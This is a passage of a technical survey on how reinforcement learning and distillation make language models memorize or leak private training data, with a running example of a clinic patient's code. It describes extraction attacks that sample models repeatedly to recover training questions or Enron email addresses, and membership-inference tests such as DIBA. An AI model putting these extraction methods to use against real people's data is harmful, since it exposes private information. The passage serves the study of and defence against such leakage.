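Barbero and colleagues also compared the probabilities that the model gave to the training questions before and after reinforcement learning. Many had risen, some from about 10⁻¹¹ to 10⁻⁵. At 10⁻¹¹, the model would write a given question about once in 100 billion attempts, and at 10⁻⁵ about once in 100,000. So reinforcement learning can make it feasible for an attacker to extract a question by sampling repeatedly. The researchers do not settle what causes the increase.

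They then used the same method to copy a whole training set. They trained a model with reinforcement learning on 57,000 questions, had it generate new ones from the opening of the template, and kept 57,000 of those after filtering. A fresh copy of the base model trained only on these did about as well on four maths tests as the model trained on the originals. This matters to a company that wants to keep its training data from competitors. It is weaker evidence that private data leaks, because a made-up question can be just as useful for training as a real one. The attack also requires control of the template, which users of closed services normally lack.

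### Why the results differ

The findings of the two studies may conflict less than they seem to. Barbero and colleagues mainly show that exact copies occur, rather than how common they are. Their comparison of probabilities covered 142,770 training questions, so even a memorization rate of 0.5% would mean about 700 copied questions.

Barbero and colleagues also use a broader measure of memorization than Pappu and colleagues, who require nearly the same characters. The broader measure compares embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. In one example, a model reproduced a multiple-choice problem but changed most of the wrong options. The embedding similarity was 0.986, but the character similarity was 0.699, well below the usual threshold of 0.9. Barbero and colleagues estimate that character matching misses at least nine-tenths of such cases. However, they measured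 this on fine-tuning data from another model, OLMo 2, and the figure may not hold for reinforcement learning.

For privacy, the right measure depends on the secret. A letter that changes Mrs Lind's code from 4071 to 5512 is almost identical in meaning to the original but doesn't reveal the code. A sentence about "tablets for her blood sugar" reveals her diagnosis even if the record uses different words. But the choice of measure can't explain the exact copies from Open-Reasoner-Zero, which would count as matches under either one.

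The number of passes doesn't explain the difference on its own either, since Pappu and colleagues found few memorized prompts after 70 passes. The KL penalty may explain part of it. The developers of Open-Reasoner-Zero used none, and the memorization rate that Pappu and colleagues measured rose as they weakened theirs. But the rate stayed below 0.5% even at their weakest setting, and Barbero and colleagues had no version of the model trained with a penalty to compare, so their results can't show how much its absence mattered.

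Prior exposure seems the most likely explanation. Open-Reasoner-Zero started from Qwen2.5, whose pretraining data may well have included the same maths questions or similar ones. Barbero and colleagues found that OLMo 2 was much more likely to memorize a fine-tuning example if similar examples had appeared earlier in training. The programs in Pappu and colleagues' tests, by contrast, were newly written.

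If a question has 40 tokens, a probability of 10⁻¹¹ for the whole question means an average of about 53% per token (the 40th root of 10⁻¹¹), and the rise to 10⁻⁵ would lift that average to 75%. The base model would therefore have predicted the question quite well before any reinforcement learning. It could have seen the question before, or the question could just have been short and written in a standard form. A random code could not start out so likely, because the model would have to guess each digit.

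The random strings that Chen and colleagues planted support the same conclusion. No model could have seen them in pretraining, and reinforcement learning left hardly any trace of them. A stronger test would train a model like Open-Reasoner-Zero on invented questions with random details and then try to extract those details. For now, the low rates from newly written programs are probably a better guide to what would happen to Mrs Lind's record than the exact copies of maths questions, if her record was never in the base model's training data.

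### Detecting that a prompt was used

Someone may be able to tell that a prompt was in the training set even if nobody can extract it. The usual membership tests are little help here because they measure how well a model predicts a fixed text. *Detecting Data Contamination from Reinforcement Learning Post-training for Large Language Models* (2025) explains that they work for pretraining and fine-tuning but become unreliable after reinforcement learning.

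Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Data Membership in Reinforcement Learning With Verifiable Rewards*, therefore look for changes in the model's behaviour. Their method, DIBA, needs the finished model, the version from before reinforcement learning and a program that checks answers. It samples eight answers to a prompt from each version, then measures how often each version answers correctly and how far the finished model's token probabilities have moved from the earlier version's. A small classifier, trained on prompts whose membership the auditor already knows, combines these measurements into a score.

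Liu and colleagues tested DIBA on Qwen2.5 models with three and seven billion parameters after up to 60 training passes through a set of maths problems. DIBA's AUROC was between 0.71 and 0.84, while the best of the older methods reached 0.65. At a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, DIBA identified between 7% and 15% of the training prompts, and none of the older methods identified more than 1.6%.

How well DIBA works depends heavily on what the model learned from a prompt. The table shows the AUROC for the larger model under GRPO and under DAPO, a variant that drops the KL penalty and skips prompts whose answers all pass or all fail:

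| Prompts | GRPO | DAPO |
|---|---|---|
| Solved every time, before and after training | 0.525 | 0.485 |
| Never solved, before or after training | 0.661 | 0.528 |
| All other prompts | 0.877 | 0.937 |
| All prompts together | 0.750 | 0.819 |

The formula for the advantage explains most of this. If all the answers to a prompt succeed, or all fail, the advantages are zero and the prompt barely changes the model. DIBA's false alarms are mostly easy prompts that were not in the training data but on which the model improved anyway. For a clinic, this means that a record the model learned from is easier to detect than one it could already handle.

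A stronger KL penalty gave little protection. In the one case where it clearly made prompts harder to detect at a low false-alarm rate, the model had also learned almost nothing from training. A developer who wants a firm limit on what can be inferred about each prompt would need prompt-level differential privacy.

DIBA is a demanding test, and a classifier trained on models from one algorithm worked much less well on models from another. It suits an auditor with full access better than someone who can only use a chat window. Testing it on maths may also have made it look more effective than it would on other data. *OLMo-Detect* (2026), which compares existing membership tests on matched data from several stages of training, found that curated maths data was much easier to detect than any other kind. But DIBA still reached an AUROC of about 0.7 on tasks that involved following instructions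 or using software tools.

An outsider who sees only a model's text can also test whether a prompt was used in training. Zhang and colleagues, who studied the repeated phrases, found that a model's answers to its training prompts become more alike. Their test samples 32 answers to a prompt and counts the edits needed to turn each answer into the most similar other answer. Fewer edits suggest that the prompt was used in training. The test had an average AUROC of 0.70 across eight models. On the one model where they tried rewording the prompts, the AUROC fell only from 0.72 to 0.71.

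The figure for Open-Reasoner-Zero was 0.75, but a simple test of how predictable the text was to the model reached 0.72, so reinforcement learning may have little to do with the result. For this model and three other public ones, Zhang and colleagues took the comparison problems from different collections, some of them very hard, and differences in difficulty could make answers more or less alike. Results for four other models, which had a more controlled comparison, ranged from 0.57 to 0.80.

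In a further experiment, they added problems from a public test to a model's reinforcement learning and found that their method worked better on the problems the model seemed less likely to have seen in pretraining. This is worrying for private data, because private records are presumably new to the model too. That makes it harder for reinforcement learning to get the model to repeat them word for word, but perhaps easier for an outsider to detect that the clinic used them.

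### Old memories become easier to reach

Reinforcement learning can also expose private data that was never in its prompts. In *Reinforcement Learning on Benign Facts Amplifies Leakage of Memorized Private Data*, Zhang and Mireshghallah (2026) trained three models on 1,052 short factual questions, such as a little-known person's date of birth. None of this data contained an email address. Before and after training, they asked the models for the email addresses of 200 former employees of Enron, an energy company whose internal emails are public and often end up in training data. They left out addresses that followed an obvious pattern, such as first name, dot, last name.

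| Model | Addresses recalled before | Addresses recalled after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.5% | 5.0% |
| Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | 5.0% | 13.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 15.5% | 37.0% |

For DeepSeek-V3.1, the number of addresses rose from 31 to 74. The models also produced more real addresses when the researchers asked for any addresses without naming anyone.

The factual questions did not contain these addresses, so the addresses must already have been in the models' weights. Cooper (2026) distinguishes what a model has memorized from what it writes in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*. Here, extraction increased although the models memorized no new addresses.

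A small increase in the probability of a correct answer can make private information much easier to extract. If a model gives someone's correct address in 1% of attempts, the chance of getting it at least once in ten attempts is about 10%. If training raises the rate to 5%, that chance rises to about 40%. Training on factual questions rewards a model for recalling obscure facts, which seems to make it better at recalling other obscure facts too.

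Zhang and Mireshghallah also checked whether the increase came from better guessing or more willingness to answer. The models never produced any of 100 invented addresses for people who did not exist, and when DeepSeek-V3.1 listed addresses freely, the share that were real stayed at 82%. Neither result suggests better guessing. DeepSeek-V3.1 refused equally often before and after training, but the other two models refused somewhat less often afterward, which may explain part of their increase.

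The reported figures are probably near the upper end of the effect, since they come from the best checkpoint for each model and the training had no KL penalty. They also cover only one company and one kind of personal data.

Other work supports the idea that later training can expose text a model memorized earlier. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (2026) reports that ordinary fine-tuning led models to reproduce long passages from copyrighted books that were not in the fine-tuning data. Cooper rejects the study's headline figures for how much of a book was memorized, because they count matches of only five words, while researchers usually require about 37. But he accepts the long passages as genuine and considers it well established that fine-tuning can bring out memorized text. *Learning to Detect Language Model Training Data via Active Reconstruction* (2026) uses the effect to test whether a model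 was trained on a given text. It rewards the model for reconstructing the text from its opening, on the assumption that this is easier if the model has trained on the text before. On competition maths problems planted in earlier training, one version reached an AUROC of 0.859.

Reinforcement learning doesn't always make previously memorized data easier to extract. In Pappu and colleagues' experiments, it left the rate at which the model reproduced memorized file paths unchanged or reduced it. Their reward favoured good code completions, whereas Zhang and Mireshghallah rewarded the recall of facts, which may explain the opposite results. The effect on a clinic's model would probably depend on what the clinic rewarded. If the clinic had earlier fine-tuned the model on letters that contained patients' codes, it should test for those codes again after any reinforcement learning, even if the new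 prompts contained nothing private.

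## Teaching a model from a context it will not see again

In fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, the model being trained has the private text in its context, and users will usually give it similar text later. In distillation, only the teacher has the text in its context. The student will be used without it, so anything the student gained from the text must be in its weights. Whether this is a failure depends on what the developer wanted the weights to store.

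### Hints available only in training

The idea is older than language models. Vashist and Vapnik (2009), in *A new learning paradigm*, pointed out that human teachers give students explanations, comments and comparisons as well as examples with the right answers. Their learning program therefore receives triplets (x, x*, y) instead of the usual pairs (x, y), where x is an input, y is its answer and x* is the privileged information. Gavrilov (2012), in *SVM+*, gives a medical example from their work. The input x is a patient's current symptoms, y is the outcome of a treatment after a year, and x* is how the symptoms developed over three months. A doctor making a prediction on the first day doesn't have x*, but the archive has it for past patients.

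Vapnik and Izmailov (2015), in *Learning Using Privileged Information*, explain why this can help. They use support vector machines, which look for a boundary between two classes, such as cancerous and harmless biopsy images. When no boundary separates the classes perfectly, the program must estimate both the boundary and a "slack" for each training example, which measures how far the example falls short of its proper side. If a teacher supplied the slacks, the program would only have to estimate the boundary. The avoidable error would then shrink roughly in proportion to 1/n instead of 1/√n, where n is the number of examples, so about 320 examples could reduce it as much as 100,000 otherwise would. Real teachers don't know the slacks, so the program estimates them from the privileged information, x*, such as a pathologist's written report that helps it work out which images are hard to classify.

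The finished rule needs only the image. It compares a new image with some of the training images and takes a weighted sum of the results. The rule therefore keeps some training images but none of the reports, which affect it only through those weights. *One Symptom, Three Levers* concludes that privileged information should help a student learn, not give it something to copy. The support vector machine's design enforces this by letting the reports do no more than mark hard examples, but nothing in the design of a language model, which has billions of weights, restricts a hint in this way.

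### Moving a context into the weights

Context distillation is a more direct way to put a text to use. Askell and colleagues described it in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021). They had a long prompt that made a model behave as a helpful, polite assistant, but it took up space in the context window and cost computing time whenever anyone used the model. Fine-tuning on the prompt would have taught the model to expect text like the prompt. They wanted the model to write what it would write *after reading* the prompt. So they trained it, without the prompt, to match its own probabilities with the prompt. The usual measure of the mismatch is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

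KL(teacher ‖ student) = sum over all tokens v of p_T(v) × log[p_T(v) / p_S(v)]

where p_T and p_S are the probabilities that teacher and student give to v as the next token. It is zero when they agree completely.

Askell and colleagues' prompt consisted of fourteen sample conversations, according to *Efficient Knowledge Injection in LLMs via Self-Distillation* (2024). It put a behaviour into the weights. Many other prompts would have made the model just as polite, so it is hard to tell from the finished student which one the teacher was given.

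Distillation can also transfer a skill from the context to the weights. In *Learning by Distilling Context* (2022), Snell and colleagues let a model read instructions and reason on a scratchpad, then trained it to give the same final answer from the task alone. They did the same with worked examples of turning questions into database queries, and this beat ordinary training on those examples by 9%. The student needs the general skill rather than the particular examples that helped to produce it, but if those examples were private, it might also learn some of their details.

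A student can state a fact such as Mrs Lind's code without her record only if its weights contain that fact. *Efficient Knowledge Injection* aims to store facts from raw documents in a model's weights. A company teaching a model its product catalogue would want this, but for the clinic it would be leakage.

A medical record can show the teacher how gently to write to an anxious patient, how to explain a change of dose and what the patient's code is. The clinic wants the student to learn only the first two, but the loss trains it to match the teacher on all three. *One Symptom, Three Levers* borrows a test from robotics: a hint helps only if the student can reconstruct it from what it will have later. In one experiment, an agent that saw the exact layout of a road successfully taught another that had only a camera, because the layout was visible in the camera's picture. A random code can't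 be worked out from a request for a letter, so the student can only guess it or remember it.

### Documents compiled into adapters and caches

Some recent methods deliberately store documents in a model's weights, with little work per document. *Doc-to-LoRA* (Charakorn, Cetin and colleagues, 2026) trains a hypernetwork, a second network that reads a document and produces a LoRA adapter for a language model. This training takes many documents and much gradient descent, but the hypernetwork can then turn a new document into an adapter by reading it once, with no further training. The language model then answers questions using the adapter instead of the text.

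One of their tests closely resembles the clinic's problem. They hid a sentence such as "The special magic number is 0042" in a long stretch of irrelevant text. The two-billion-parameter language model received the adapter and the question but none of the text. It gave the right number almost every time for documents up to about 40,000 tokens long, although the hypernetwork had trained on documents of at most 256 tokens. On ordinary reading comprehension questions, a more general version reached 82.5% of the score the same model achieved with the passage in its context.

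In the canary experiments, a model usually had to see a hidden code several times before storing it. With the network that Charakorn and colleagues built, one reading is enough, which shows that a small change to the weights can hold an arbitrary four-digit number. A single training step on a letter isn't necessarily as dangerous, because their network was built for storage and ordinary fine-tuning has another goal.

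Other methods leave the model's weights unchanged. In *Cartridges* (2025), Eyuboglu and colleagues trained a small key-value cache, called a cartridge, for each collection of documents. Gradient descent adjusts the keys and values in the cartridge so that they can replace the larger set the model would compute by reading the text. The model first generates conversations about parts of the text. A teacher then reads the relevant part, a student reads only the cartridge, and training adjusts the cartridge so that the student's probabilities match the teacher's. Cartridges performed as well as the full text on difficult tests and used 38.6 times less memory. *Cartridges at Scale* (2026) reports compression ratios of 10 to 100, and in *Cartridges++* (2026) the model uses the finished cache to answer new questions without access to the document.

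The premise of fixed weights has to cover cartridges, as well as LoRA adapters and soft prompts, and a checksum of the original weight file would not detect them. One advantage of cartridges over ordinary fine-tuning is that, if each patient has a separate cartridge, the clinic can delete one patient's without changing the others.

Some researchers see compiling documents into weights as a way to protect them. In *Privacy-Preserving Reasoning with Knowledge-Distilled Parametric Retrieval Augmented Generation* (2025), a cloud service works with document-specific LoRA weights so that users needn't expose their documents as plain text. The study tested an attack that trained decoders on nearly 30,000 pairs of documents and their LoRA weights, then tried them on 100 other pairs. The stronger decoder wrote fluent text but missed the key information, and the study concludes that precise private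 details are extremely difficult to recover.

That is reassuring about one attack, but an attacker who can run the model with the adapter can more easily ask it questions, as Charakorn and colleagues did with the magic number. If the adapter lets the model answer a question about a private detail, anyone who can ask that question can learn the detail.

The choice of training questions also affects what the student learns. Charakorn and colleagues distinguish distillation on a single question from distillation on many, and they need the second because they want the document to be available for unforeseen questions. The student learns about the document only through the teacher's probabilities, so it cannot learn the code if the training questions never make those probabilities depend on the code. A cartridge trained on conversations about every part of Mrs Lind's record will probably contain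 the code, but one trained only on the question of how to greet her may not.

### On-policy self-distillation step by step

On-policy self-distillation (OPSD) uses almost the same procedure for a different purpose. In *Self-Distilled Reasoner*, Zhao, Xie and colleagues (2026) wanted to improve a model's mathematics using worked solutions instead of a larger teacher model. One of their example problems is to find the derivative of 3x² + 2x − 5 at x = 2. Training goes as follows.

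1. The student receives only the problem and writes an answer. It may make mistakes.
2. The teacher, which is the same model, receives the problem and the reference solution (the derivative is 6x + 2, which gives 14). An instruction asks it to understand the solution and then solve the problem in its own way.
3. The teacher writes nothing, however. The program places the student's answer after the teacher's prompt, and at every position the teacher gives its probabilities for the next token.
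4. The program computes the divergence between the two sets of probabilities at each position and averages it over the answer.
5. Gradient descent changes the weights so that the student's probabilities move towards the teacher's, which it treats as fixed targets. The student then attempts further problems.

Zhao and colleagues report that this procedure matched reinforcement learning with GRPO on competition mathematics while generating far fewer tokens. Besides solutions, *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (2026) lists demonstrations, feedback on the student's attempt and reusable instructions as possible hints.

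At each position, the push on a token's logit is proportional to p_T − p_S. Suppose the student is drafting a letter to Mrs Lind and has reached "please quote". It doesn't have her record, so it gives each digit a probability of 0.1. The teacher has the record and gives the digit 4 a probability of 0.999. The push on the 4 is therefore proportional to 0.899, almost the same as in fine-tuning with the code hidden in the input. The student is in the same position as the models that memorized most, even though the teacher has the record in its context during training.

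Two details of the algorithm can weaken this push. In a variant Zhao and colleagues describe, the update uses only the token the student wrote. If the student wrote a 5, training makes 5 less likely but doesn't identify 4 as the right digit. The student learns that 4 is right only when it happens to write a 4, about one time in ten.

The other detail is a cap on how much any single vocabulary entry can add to the divergence. Zhao and colleagues introduced it because stylistic words were dominating the training signal. Hossain, Kousar and Tourni (2026), in *Overcoming Scaling Limits in On-Policy Self-Distillation for LLM Reasoning*, prove that once an entry reaches the cap, the teacher no longer raises the student's probability of that token. They used a cap of 0.05. The first digit of Mrs Lind's code would contribute 0.999 × ln(0.999/0.1), or about 2.3, so on this arithmetic the capped loss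 would hardly teach it. The cap may therefore protect random codes by accident, but it still lets smaller differences through, and a developer might reasonably remove it to improve training.

OPSD and context distillation differ mainly in how they pair contexts with questions. In *On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models*, Ye, Dong and colleagues (2026) also have the student answer without the context and then move it towards a teacher that has the context, though they use the divergence in the opposite direction. They pair one context with many questions because they want to compress that context into the student's weights. In OPSD each question has its own hint, and the developer hopes that the student will learn to solve problems in general and forget the individual hints.

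### The loss a student cannot remove

Yang and colleagues argue that OPSD asks the student for something impossible. The teacher's predictions depend on the hint, and a student without the hint can't reproduce that dependence. Call the question (together with the answer so far) X, the hint R and the next token Y. The best the student can do is to match the *average teacher*, the mean of the teacher's probabilities over all the hints that might go with the question. Yang and colleagues prove that

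OPSD loss = KL(average teacher ‖ student) + I(Y; R | X)

The first term is the ideal loss, which a student can reduce to zero. The second is the conditional mutual information between the token and the hint, which measures how much the hint reveals about the teacher's next token to someone who already knows the question.

The proof splits the logarithm that the loss averages, log(p_T / p_S), into log(p_T / average) + log(average / p_S). Averaged over the hints, the first term becomes the mutual information and the second becomes the ideal loss. The mutual information doesn't depend on the student's probabilities, so changing them can't reduce it.

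Take a question whose answer is a single bit, 0 or 1. The hint gives the bit, which is equally likely to be either, and the teacher predicts that value with probability 0.9. The average teacher gives 1 a probability of (0.9 + 0.1)/2 = 0.5. The table shows the student's loss in bits, using logarithms to base 2:

| Student's probability for 1 | Loss when the hint is 1 | Loss when the hint is 0 | Average loss |
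|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| 0.7 | 0.17 | 1.15 | 0.66 |
| 0.9 | 0.00 | 2.54 | 1.27 |

A student without access to the bit does best by predicting 0.5, which leaves a loss of 0.53 bits. If it predicts 0.7 instead, the ideal loss adds 0.13 bits, for a total of 0.66.

Hossain and colleagues prove the same result and add that the best student is at least as uncertain as the teacher is on average. In the example, the student's prediction has 1 bit of uncertainty and the teacher's has 0.47 bits, a difference of the same 0.53 bits as before.

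Since the mutual information doesn't depend on the student's weights, it also drops out of the average gradient. Yang and colleagues accept that this average is harmless, but they are concerned about the gradients from single examples. If the student assigns a probability of 0.5 to 1, training pushes the logit for 1 up by 0.4 when the hint is 1 and down by 0.4 when it is 0. These pushes cancel on average, but each depends entirely on the hint. Early in training, the part of the gradient shared by all hints is large, and the student improves. As the student approaches the average teacher, the shared part shrinks while the hint-specific deviations stay the same size. Yang and colleagues argue that these deviations then build up and lead the weights to encode links between questions and hints.

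Their formula for the size of the deviations leaves out some cross terms, as they acknowledge in their proof, so it gives a mean square of 0.08 in this example instead of the true 0.16. This doesn't affect the main point, since the deviations exist either way. The larger gap is in the last step, from deviations to memory, which they argue for in words but don't prove. If the bit is a fresh coin toss every time, the student's prediction drifts a little above or below 0.5 and the average gradient pulls it back. The student stores nothing useful, because past tosses don't help to predict the next one. The pushes can build up into a memory only if the same push recurs whenever the same question does.

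It is also unclear how large the mutual information is in real training. Hossain and colleagues analyzed the sources of the difference between teacher and student. For Qwen3-1.7B, the content of the reference solution accounted for 29.6% of the difference, and the rest came from the prompt template and the instructions around the solution. For the four-billion-parameter model, the solution's content accounted for 17.3%.

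The teacher's advantage was also larger when the student's attempt was going wrong. When Hossain and colleagues truncated attempts that had ended in a wrong answer and let the smaller model continue them, it reached the right answer 77% of the time with the solution and 37% without it. For attempts that had ended correctly, the figures were 99% and 95%. The teacher's scores presumably also reveal the most about the solution when the student is failing.

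### One fixed hint per question

A real training set usually pairs each question with one hint, and this changes the calculation. Suppose there are 1,000 questions, each with its own bit. Half of the bits are 1 and half are 0, and each question's bit never changes. Whenever question 17 comes up, its hint is 1 and the push is upwards. A student that can tell the questions apart can learn to output 0.9 for every question whose bit is 1 and 0.1 for the others. It then matches the teacher and has no excess loss, although it is never given a hint.

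This is consistent with the theorem because the question determines the hint within the training set. I(Y; R | X) is therefore zero, and nothing irreducible is left.

Yang and colleagues anticipate the objection. They say the hint should be treated as uncertain even if each question has only one reference solution, because the student can neither observe the hint nor derive it from the question. That is a fair description of a student seeing the question for the first time. But gradient descent works on the pairs in the training set, where the hint is uncertain only because the student doesn't yet know it, and training can reduce that uncertainty.

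Given this correction, "irreducible" is too strong a word, and the privacy concern is more serious. With fixed pairs, the student can remove all 0.53 bits of loss by memorizing the hints, so training directly rewards memorization. The harm appears only on new questions. If the student is equally confident there and right half the time, its average loss is 1.27 bits, as in the last row of the table, compared with 0.53 bits if it had assigned a probability of 0.5.

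Whether a model memorizes the pairs depends on how often it sees them. Yang and colleagues found that the divergence stopped falling early in a run of 100 steps, and took this as a sign of the irreducible term. Their main experiments used batches of 256 and about 123,000 problems. If this run had the same settings, it covered only about a fifth of the problems and probably repeated none. In such a run, nearly every hint is new to the student, so the theorem's premise is a good approximation. They also counted the student's appeals to an unseen solution in this run, and these are then easier to explain as phrases it picked up than as memorized pairs. Many passes through a small set of records would be a much harder test of whether the student avoids memorizing them.

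In the clinic example, the wording of the student's prompt is crucial. If it says "write to Mrs Lind about her prescription", only one record matches it, and storing her code lowers the loss. If it says only "write to a patient about a repeat prescription", many records match. Suppose that 100 patients share this prompt, each with a different code, and that each code is a single token the teacher predicts with certainty. Averaged over these patients, the teacher's predictions give each code a probability of 1%, and a student that matches this average still has a loss of log₂ 100, or 6.6 bits. With 200 patients, each code would get 0.5% and the loss would be 7.6 bits.

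In practice, then, the mutual information measures how well patients can hide among each other. But even the "ideal" student is not safe. A random guess at a four-digit code succeeds 0.01% of the time, so a student that has learned the average over 100 records still makes Mrs Lind's code 100 times as likely as chance. It has in effect learned a list of the clinic's codes without the names. Leaving names out of the prompt may not give even this much protection. The students that Lu and colleagues tested received case descriptions, and a detailed description can identify a patient almost as well as a name.

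### A perfect teacher that teaches nothing

How much a teacher uses private information is a poor guide to how much the student learns. *PAST* (Feng, Feng and Chen, 2026) proves this with an artificial task. The student writes a string of bits, choosing each by a fair coin toss, and a checker accepts the string only if all the bits are the same. With ten bits, only 2 of the 1,024 possible strings pass, so the student succeeds about 0.2% of the time.

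The teacher is given the student's whole attempt in advance, including the last bit, and predicts that last bit at every position. If the teacher wrote the string itself, it would write ten copies of the same bit and always succeed. But while the student is writing, its last bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1, whatever it has written so far, so the teacher predicts 0 half of the time and 1 the other half. Averaged over attempts, the teacher gives each bit a probability of 0.5 at every position, just as the student already does. Distillation therefore changes nothing, and the student still succeeds 0.2% of the time.

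Here the student tosses new coins on every attempt, so the hint stays uncertain however often the same question returns, and memorizing can't help. Yang and colleagues assume this condition, which holds when the hint comes from the student's own fresh attempt. It doesn't hold for a reference solution or a patient's record, because these stay the same on every pass through the data.

The result also depends on training the student on its own attempts. If the student learned from strings the teacher had written, it would see only strings of all zeros or all ones. It could quickly learn to choose the first bit at random and repeat it, which would succeed every time.

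Feng and colleagues also show when a hint improves the student. The student's gain is the average benefit it gets from the teacher's changes, taken across all the hints that fit the same prompt. For example, if the teacher puts the new dose in the first sentence whichever patient's record it reads, and this improves the letters, the student learns to do the same. Details that differ from patient to patient largely cancel out, as long as many patients share the prompt.

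Their experiments on competition mathematics are consistent with this. Showing the teacher the student's complete attempt as well as the reference solution raised the student's average score by only 0.6 points over ordinary OPSD. Training the teacher without showing it the attempt added 0.1 points. Doing both added 5.6, because training had taught the teacher to turn the extra information into advice the student could follow. These figures come from one 1.7-billion-parameter model, and a single run with a larger model gained less than a point. A clinic could therefore show its teacher more of each record without getting better letters, and training on fixed pairs of prompt and record would still push the student to store what it could.

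## What experiments on self-distillation count as leakage

Training a student model on fixed pairs of prompt and record encourages it to store the record. Experiments could test whether it does, but most experiments on self-distillation count suspicious phrases or measure accuracy. Neither measurement shows whether a stranger could get 4071 out of a clinic's model.

### Citing a solution that isn't there

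Yang and colleagues ran OPSD on Qwen3-VL-8B, a model that processes both images and text. The student received only a reasoning problem, while the teacher also received a full solution written by a much larger model. Over 100 training steps, the student's outputs referred more and more often to a "reference solution" it had not been given. Its accuracy on validation problems peaked within the first 10 to 20 steps and then declined.

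The experiments also tested two variants in which the student learned from less of the teacher's output distribution. In the first, the student learned only from the teacher's most probable token at each position. In the second, it learned only from the probability the teacher assigned to the student's own most probable token. Both variants increased the student's appeals to the unseen solution. These appeals were most frequent in the first variant, less frequent in ordinary OPSD, and least frequent in the second variant.

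Yang and colleagues explain this order by "leakage bandwidth", the number of tokens through which the hint can affect an update. But ordinary OPSD has the widest bandwidth, so by that explanation it should have leaked most. They add that a single token chosen by the teacher carries the hint in a more concentrated form, which is plausible but is a second explanation, separate from bandwidth.

The damage was also smaller than the falling curve suggests. OPSD still beat the original model on all five tests of reasoning about images, averaging 52.49% against 51.49%. Reinforcement learning with GRPO averaged 53.86%, and the paper's own method, RLSD, averaged 56.18%. These averages depend heavily on when training stops.

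Two details of the set-up may have made OPSD look less stable than it is. Its learning rate was ten times that of GRPO and RLSD, because Yang and colleagues followed the original method's settings. They also refreshed the teacher's weights from the student every ten steps, whereas the original method keeps the teacher frozen, as *One Symptom, Three Levers* notes. By Yang and colleagues' argument, a teacher that changes with the student can become more sensitive to the hint during training, which would make the problem worse.

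### A keyword search in shop assistants

Penaloza, Vattikonda and colleagues (2026) looked for the same symptom in a different kind of model and got more reassuring results. In *Privileged Information Distillation for Language Models*, they trained models to serve an online shop's customers and to plan trips, using hints from successful runs by a stronger model, DeepSeek V3.1. In their main method, π-Distill, the teacher attempts the task with the hint in its context. The student, which shares the teacher's weights, learns from these attempts and their rewards.

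Their detector flags any run in which the model uses one of ten expressions, such as "hint", "secret" or "privileged information". During training, the share of flagged runs rose for every kind of hint. But when they tested Qwen3-8B without hints, the share did not rise meaningfully over 300 training steps.

The two results are consistent because the teacher produced the training runs. When the teacher writes "the hint says to look up the order first", it has a hint, so it isn't referring to missing information. Only the test runs show what the student does on its own.

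It is harder to say why this student behaved better than the one Yang and colleagues trained. It learned from rewards as well as from the teacher, and its hints listed or summarized actions instead of giving a full chain of reasoning. Penaloza and colleagues' final experiments also penalized the words that the detector searches for. If the tested model was trained with that penalty, the penalty would partly explain a low count, whatever the weights contain.

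The detector also does not measure how much private content gets through. One kind of hint gave the stronger model's actions in full, for example GetUserDetails(Name:"Kevin Lau"). Another gave only the function names, such as GetUserDetails. The hints with only function names produced the most flagged runs, even though they contained no customers' details.

### What a phrase can prove

A phrase counter records a leak when the student model cites a chart that doesn't exist and makes up the code, but it misses the leak when the student writes "please quote 4071" to the patient whose code it is without mentioning a chart.

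Some appeals make checkable claims. In the example that Yang and colleagues print, the student writes that the reference solution "uses 9 values" and therefore assumes a sample of nine prices. If the problem came from the training set and its solution used nine values, the student might have remembered that. If the problem was new, the student must have made the claim up or inferred it from the question. Even a correct 9 would be weak evidence that the student remembered the solution, because small numbers are easy to guess.

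Falling accuracy is also a poor measure of leakage. A student that relies on memorized hints should do badly on new problems, but so should one that has become overconfident, stopped checking its work or been trained for too long at a high learning rate. Accuracy could also stay high while the weights store a few hundred codes that the test doesn't cover.

### A test with secret hints

The canary method from fine-tuning would settle the matter if the secret appeared only in the teacher's context. An experiment could go as follows.

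1. Invent several hundred patients and give each a random four-digit code. Put the codes in the teacher's context, and choose a task in which a good letter quotes them, so that the teacher's probabilities depend on them.
2. Make a second dataset in which the same codes belong to different patients. Mrs Lind might have 4071 in the first and 5512 in the second. Train one student on each dataset and keep everything else the same.
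3. Remove the hints and give both students the original prompts. For every patient, rank all 10,000 possible codes by the probability that each student gives them.
4. Compare the students. If the first consistently favours the codes from the first dataset and the second favours those from the second, they must have learned them from their teachers.

The swap matters because both students learn the same codes and the same style of letter, and differ only in which code belongs to whom. A third student, trained with entirely new codes, would show whether the first two had also learned the clinic's codes without the names.

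The experiment should vary the number of passes through the data and count how often students cite the chart in the same runs. If students that cite the chart more often also rank the true codes higher, these citations would at least be a useful warning sign of leakage.

Neither Yang and colleagues nor Penaloza and colleagues report a test of this kind. Lu and colleagues come closer with a membership attack on distilled students. Its success is good evidence that distillation leaves traces of individual records in the weights, but the attacker must already have a candidate record, and recovering an unknown code is harder.

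### How much does the hint help?

A clinic could avoid much of this uncertainty if the teacher didn't need the private details. *What Does Privileged Information Add to On-Policy Self-Distillation?* (Zhang, Chow and colleagues, 2026) compared hints for the same maths problems, ranging from the bare answer to a complete chain of reasoning. For each problem, all the genuine hints ended with the same correct answer. In two control conditions, the teacher had either no hint or the answer to another problem.

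The table shows how much Qwen3-1.7B improved on 384 new problems after 100 training steps, from a starting accuracy of about 80%:

| What the teacher saw besides the problem | Average length in tokens | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 1.80 |
| The answer to another problem | 13 | 1.67 |
| The correct answer | 13 | 2.41 |
| The central idea | 76 | 2.15 |
| The steps in order | 284 | 2.80 |
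| A polished solution | 526 | 3.10 |
| A summary of the reasoning | 841 | 2.54 |
| The complete reasoning | 4,916 | 2.38 |

A teacher without a hint produced more than half of the best gain. It can help here because it works in a mode meant for long reasoning, while the student answers directly in its practice attempts. The polished solution added 1.3 points, but this was no longer statistically significant after a correction for testing six hints. The complete reasoning did no better than the bare answer, although it was almost 400 times as long.

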